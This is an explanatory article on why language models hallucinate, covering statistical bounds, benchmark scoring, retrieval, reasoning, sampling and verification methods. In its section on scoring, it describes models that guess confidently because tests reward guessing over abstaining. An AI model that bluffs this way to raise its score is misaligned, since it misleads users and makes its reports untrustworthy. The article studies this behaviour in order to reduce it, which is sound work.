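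The proof compares writing valid statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements in the judging test are valid and appear as often as they do in the training text. The other half are picked at random from a set $E$ of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors in the set, and rejecting the rest.

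Each kind of mistake on the test implies errors in the model's own writing:

- **The model accepts an error.** This error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. But the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much.
- **The model rejects valid statements.** Suppose that these make up a share $r$ of the training text, and so $r/2$ of the test. A model that matches the training text should then write statements below the threshold about a share $r$ of the time. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest are errors.

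Adding these together gives

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times (\text{share of test judged wrongly}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures how well the model is calibrated. It is the difference between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Suppose 80% of the training text lies above the threshold, but the model gives those statements a total probability of only 70%. Scaling up their probabilities by a common factor would lower the training loss, so training should keep raising them until the gap closes. A small $\delta$ is also a weak condition, since even a model that gives every statement the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero.

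#### Birthdays that appear once

Kalai and colleagues apply the bound to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text always answers a birthday question with a date. A base model that has never read about a person can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below the threshold, the model rejects every date, including the right one, and so misjudges half of the test for that person.

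If a fifth of the questions are about such people and the model has memorised all the other birthdays, it misjudges 10% of the whole test. Doubling this gives an error rate of about 20%. The term $|V|/|E|$ subtracts only about half a percentage point, even if "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer.

Nobody can directly count the people a training text leaves out. But Turing found that the share of observations that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be something not seen before. If five of ten statements are about Einstein, three about Curie and one each about two other people, the estimated chance that the next is about someone new is 2/10.

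If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, a base model should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The errors are mostly about people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once.

The full theorem includes a correction for chance, which matters less as the amount of text grows. With 100 million birthday statements, 20% of them about people who appear once, the error rate is at least 18.0% minus $\delta$, with 99% probability. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can reach an error rate of about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a similar result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

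The 20% applies to questions that mention people about as often as the training text does. Users who ask mostly about celebrities would see fewer errors, and users who ask about their neighbours would see more. The theorem also allows a model to memorise a birthday after reading it once, whereas real models usually need many repetitions. It does not cover facts that a model can work out from a pattern.

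#### What the architecture can add

The proof does not depend on attention, or even on predicting one token at a time, so it applies to a base model of any architecture. A poor architecture can add further errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives the same probabilities for each and is wrong at least half the time. A transformer can attend to "She" or "He", so attention removes this source of error.

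The form of the input can also cause errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and found the single D. Storchan explains in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, a French commentary from March 2026, that reasoning helps when the answer follows from the question. It cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

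Storchan also writes that, according to OpenAI, hallucinations are inherent in the "statistical architecture" of language models. This is misleading if it suggests that they are unavoidable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of research by Kalai and colleagues, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable.

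Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a simple system that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system does not imitate ordinary text, so its $\delta$ is large and the bound does not apply. Later training can likewise make a chatbot imitate the training text less and abstain more. DeepSeek-V3 had been through later training but still guessed Kalai's birthday, so the bound for base models cannot fully explain such errors.

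### Why guessing survives later training

According to Kalai and colleagues, models keep guessing because most tests reward it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, or about 0.003, while "I don't know" scores 0.

The effect on a ranking can be large. Suppose that two models each know the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions. Model A says "I don't know" to the other 400. Model B guesses and gets 20% of them right, which gives it 80 more correct answers and 320 wrong ones. Their scores depend on the penalty for a wrong answer:

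| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 680 |
| 0.25 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 600 | 360 |

Without a penalty, the model that makes 320 false statements ranks higher. With a penalty of $\lambda$, the break-even confidence is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, as in the first section. At a penalty of 0.25, the break-even confidence is 20%, so the two models tie.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the confidence threshold $t$ first and setting the penalty to match:

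$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A 50% threshold requires a penalty of 1, and a 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9. For 75%, the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades each response on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. The researchers therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. They expect more hallucination tests to achieve little, because a model that abstains would still score worse on all the others.

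They also want each question to state the threshold, as some school exams state the penalty for wrong answers. A model could then balance answering and abstaining to suit that threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bolder model under others, so no single model is best. Since stating the penalty in the prompt did not work well in *Honesty over Accuracy*, developers would probably also have to use such scoring in training.

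The calculation proves that these tests reward guessing. It does not prove that the tests cause chatbots to guess, because that would also require developers to train or select models for high scores. Developers probably do this, given how much attention the rankings get, but the paper includes no test of it. The best evidence comes from experiments such as *TruthRL*, in which changing the training reward for abstention changed how often the model hallucinated.

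Penalties for wrong answers can only discourage answers in which the model has low confidence. A model that is 95% confident in a popular misconception will still give it as an answer when the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. A threshold also works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a chart that Kalai and colleagues reproduce from OpenAI, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

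## How much do search, reasoning and outside checks improve accuracy?

At least one widely used benchmark, AA-Omniscience, already penalises wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. It tests how well models recall facts about law, health, business, software and other fields. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs it, gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

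### How accurate are current models?

Suppose that a model answers a share $A$ of the questions correctly and a share $E$ wrongly. The benchmark reports three figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = A, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{E}{1-A}, \qquad \text{net score} = A - E$$

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or answering in part, on the questions it did not get right. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong.

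On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the benchmark from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. The figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published figures using the definitions above.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ≈59 | ≈5 | 11 | 54 |
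| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | ≈22 | ≈69 | 46 |

Fable gets more questions right than Gemini, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. About a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong, which is bad but far below 69%. Gemini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are not among the leaders listed.

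Accuracy and the hallucination rate can rise together when a model abstains less. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Fable 5.1's accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed the same. The hallucination rate makes the change look larger because it divides the wrong answers by a smaller number of missed questions. Anthropic reports the same pattern for the closely related Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers.

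Hallucination rates don't have to rise with accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher.

OpenAI reported a far lower hallucination rate for Astra, first announcing 4.2% and then changing it to 2% the same afternoon, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. The gap between 2% and 51% is too large for such fixes to explain, so the two tests must be measuring different things under the same name.

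A plain accuracy score avoids this confusion but doesn't show how a model fails. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short factual questions, most asking for a date, person, number or place (Epoch AI, *SimpleQA Verified*). Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% of them right, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other 27.9% could be wrong answers, abstentions or a mixture.

### Finding a source and reporting it correctly

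SimpleQA Verified tests what a model can recall, but retrieval-augmented generation can supply facts that the weights lack. The model or a separate program turns the question into a search query, a search engine returns pages, and software adds text from those pages to the prompt. Google DeepMind measured a 55% drop in the error rate between the same two Gemini models on questions that allow search, and a 35% drop on questions that test memory.

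Each step can go wrong. The query may not fit the question, the best-matching page may contain false information, or the software may pass on an excerpt that omits the important detail. Even when the prompt contains the right text, the model may add claims that the text does not support, or answer from memory instead, as in the conflicts described earlier.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) measures how much search reduces hallucination. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims, and a grader counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. In programming, the grader instead looks for packages,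 functions and arguments that do not exist, and counts the whole response as hallucinated if it finds even one.

| Hallucination rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
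| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5. Rates rose for Opus in programming and for GPT-5.2 in law, but both increases are small enough to be chance. The rates are high partly because the questions call for obscure details and partly because a true claim with a wrong citation counts as hallucinated. They are not estimates of how often a chatbot says something false in ordinary use, and both models are now several versions old.

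For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted wrong references separately from unsupported content, though a claim can have both faults. The last column, calculated from their results, covers only claims with correct references.

| Research questions (%) | Wrong reference | Unsupported content | Unsupported despite a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | ≈74 |
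| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | ≈24 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 | ≈66 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4 | 51.6 | ≈49 |

With search, more than nine in ten references were correct for both models. But even when GPT-5.2 cited a real paper correctly, the paper did not support the claim about half the time.

A model needs only a paper's title and authors to cite it, and many other papers and web pages repeat those, but to report a finding it needs the right passage, which may appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. They could therefore cite a paper from a search result and fill in the details from memory. One model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change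 over time.

Opus cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between the two models. If so, Opus did better partly because its sources were easier to read.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, still has a version of this problem. In exercises with expert biology teams, Anthropic found that the model sometimes cites literature of only shallow relevance, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic gives no rate that could be compared with HalluHard.

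### Training a model not to remember

If memory interferes with the supplied text, developers could try to train a model that memorizes less. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowledgeless Language Models* by replacing names in the training text with placeholders, while keeping numbers and dates. A sentence about Marie Curie's birthplace might begin with "PERSON184" instead of her name. The placeholder stays the same throughout one document but changes between documents, so the model can learn how sentences about people work without learning much about Curie.

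When a user asks a question, software replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages in the same way, then restores the original names in the answer. For each model of this kind, the researchers trained a standard model with the same design and the same amount of training text. The models had at most 3 billion parameters.

The models trained on placeholders could recall almost nothing without a supplied text. With passages from a Wikipedia search, they did better than the standard models:

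| Test | Standard model | Trained on placeholders | Abstention (standard → placeholders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% → 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% → 17% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% → 20% |

The paper reports a relative improvement of 20–25%. That figure matches the results on the two question-answering tests, but the improvement on FEVER was only about 6%. The advantage was larger when the search missed the right passage (62.7 against 54.3) than when it found it (89.4 against 86.1). Other ways of disrupting the training text, such as masking random tokens or shuffling names, helped only slightly, so the benefit seems to come from hiding the names.

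The researchers used small models with little training and fine-tuned them separately for each test. A standard model of this size stores few facts, and many of those may be wrong. A large model would lose far more useful knowledge under this method. The method also removes a defence against bad sources. A standard model may reject a page's claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but a model given only placeholders for the tower and the city can't use stored facts to detect the error.

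### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model can use the steps it writes to combine facts, use one fact to recall another, or find contradictions between its statements. But it cannot supply a fact it never learned unless it also has a search tool.

On HalluHard's legal questions, reasoning at the lowest setting cut GPT-5.2's rate of hallucinated claims from 46.4% to 28.8%. The rate was 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest, so most of the gain came from turning reasoning on at all. Extra effort also had little effect in the earlier work on recalling and recognising facts. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, averaging a hallucination rate of 76.8% across the four fields, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary model.

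More reasoning can also produce more claims. On the legal questions, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell slightly between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the number of claims available for grading rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 547 to about 651. The full increase may be larger, because the grader took at most five claims from each response.

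A model can also carry forward a mistake from text it has already written. In the fields that require citations, 3–20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later in the conversation, and hallucination rates tended to rise from turn to turn. In programming the rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

Reasoning may help a model decide when to abstain. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models learn just enough about an obscure item in training to make a guess worthwhile. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain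 less.

### Asking the same question many times

If a model picks its tokens at random from a distribution, a single answer may be an unlucky draw. Repeated sampling generates several answers and keeps the most common one. Suppose that there are only two possible answers and each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority of an odd number $n$ of samples is then right with probability

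$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each independent sample has probability $p = 0.6$ of being correct, a majority vote is correct 68% of the time with 5 samples and 85% with 25. With $p = 0.4$, a vote of 25 samples is correct 15% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample. Adding samples makes the vote more likely to select the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is true.

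Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, checked whether models' confident errors went away when they asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a confabulation. They then tested, on two models, 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination. The methods that correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which were also hard to detect.

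For a typical semantic illusion, only about 17% of the paraphrases gave the right answer in the Gemma model and 13% in the Llama model. A vote across the paraphrases would pick the right answer only if the wrong answers were scattered among many alternatives. A user without the answer key cannot tell which paraphrases worked.

A single success is also weak evidence that the model had learned the fact. A model that picked at random from ten plausible answers would have about a 96% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent tries. Kim and colleagues caution that their labels depend on the set of versions tested and that nobody can confirm from the outside what a model knows. Testing more versions can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse.

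### Checking one claim at a time

Unlike voting, which compares a model's answers with one another, claim-by-claim checking compares them with sources. SAFE, a common method, splits a response into factual claims, searches the web for each one, and uses a language model to check whether the results support it. Because this check uses only the snippets that a search engine returns, SAFE may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table that the snippets leave out, or accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous.

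The grader for HalluHard reads further. For each claim outside programming, it works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the claim along with its citation.
2. It writes a search query, looks at five results and decides whether it needs to search again, up to five times.
3. Software downloads the most promising pages, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words that are most relevant to the claim.
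4. The model decides whether the reference is correct and whether the text supports the claim. If it cannot decide, a model that can search the web by itself takes over.

On more than 120 claims from ten responses, this grader agreed with human annotators about content 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time and took around ten hours to annotate the ten responses.

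A chatbot could use such a grader, which unlike a vote brings in outside evidence, to remove unsupported claims before the user sees them. As a rough example, suppose that 30% of claims are unsupported and the grader classifies 88% of both supported and unsupported claims correctly. Only about 5.5% of the claims it passes would then be unsupported, but it would also delete 12% of the supported claims.

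Splitting a response into claims can remove context that the grader needs. In programming, a function may be defined earlier in the same response, so a grader that searched for the function by itself would find nothing and wrongly count it as invented. Fan and colleagues therefore had the grader read the whole response for programming. The grader is also a language model and makes errors of its own. Even a perfect grader would only establish that the cited source supports the claim, and the source could still be wrong.

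### A checker that does not rely on a model's judgement

Ordinary software can settle some claims about code. If a model recommends the function `pandas.read_jsonl`, calling it produces an error because the function does not exist. That error is much better evidence than another model's opinion, but code that runs may still do something other than what the model described.

A formal proof checker provides a stronger check. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, with a proof checked by machine in the Lean language. The hypothesis is roughly that, for some fixed $\delta > 0$, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with $n$ variables in fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ steps. A 3-SAT problem asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula.

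Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to write the statement in Lean's formal language and define terms such as "algorithm" and "step". The proof must then derive that statement from Lean's axioms and earlier theorems, using only permitted rules. A small program called the kernel checks every inference and rejects the proof if one fails, regardless of whether a person or a transformer wrote it or how confident the author was. If an attention head matches the wrong lemma while the model is writing, the worst result is a proof that the kernel rejects.

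With a checker like this, repeated sampling can succeed even when the model's usual output is wrong. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a valid proof, 500 attempts have about a 99.3% chance of producing at least one, and the kernel will identify it. A majority vote among the same 500 attempts would almost certainly choose an invalid one.

Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement. If the definition of 3-SAT had accidentally left out the hard formulas, Lean could have accepted a proof of a much less interesting theorem, so people still have to check that the definitions match the intended problem. The proof also doesn't show that the new algorithm is fast enough to be useful in practice, or that a news article about it is accurate.

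Most factual claims, like those in the news article, can't be proved by logic alone. Someone could write "the treaty was signed in 1951" in Lean, but they would have to add the date as an assumption, and Lean would also accept 1952.
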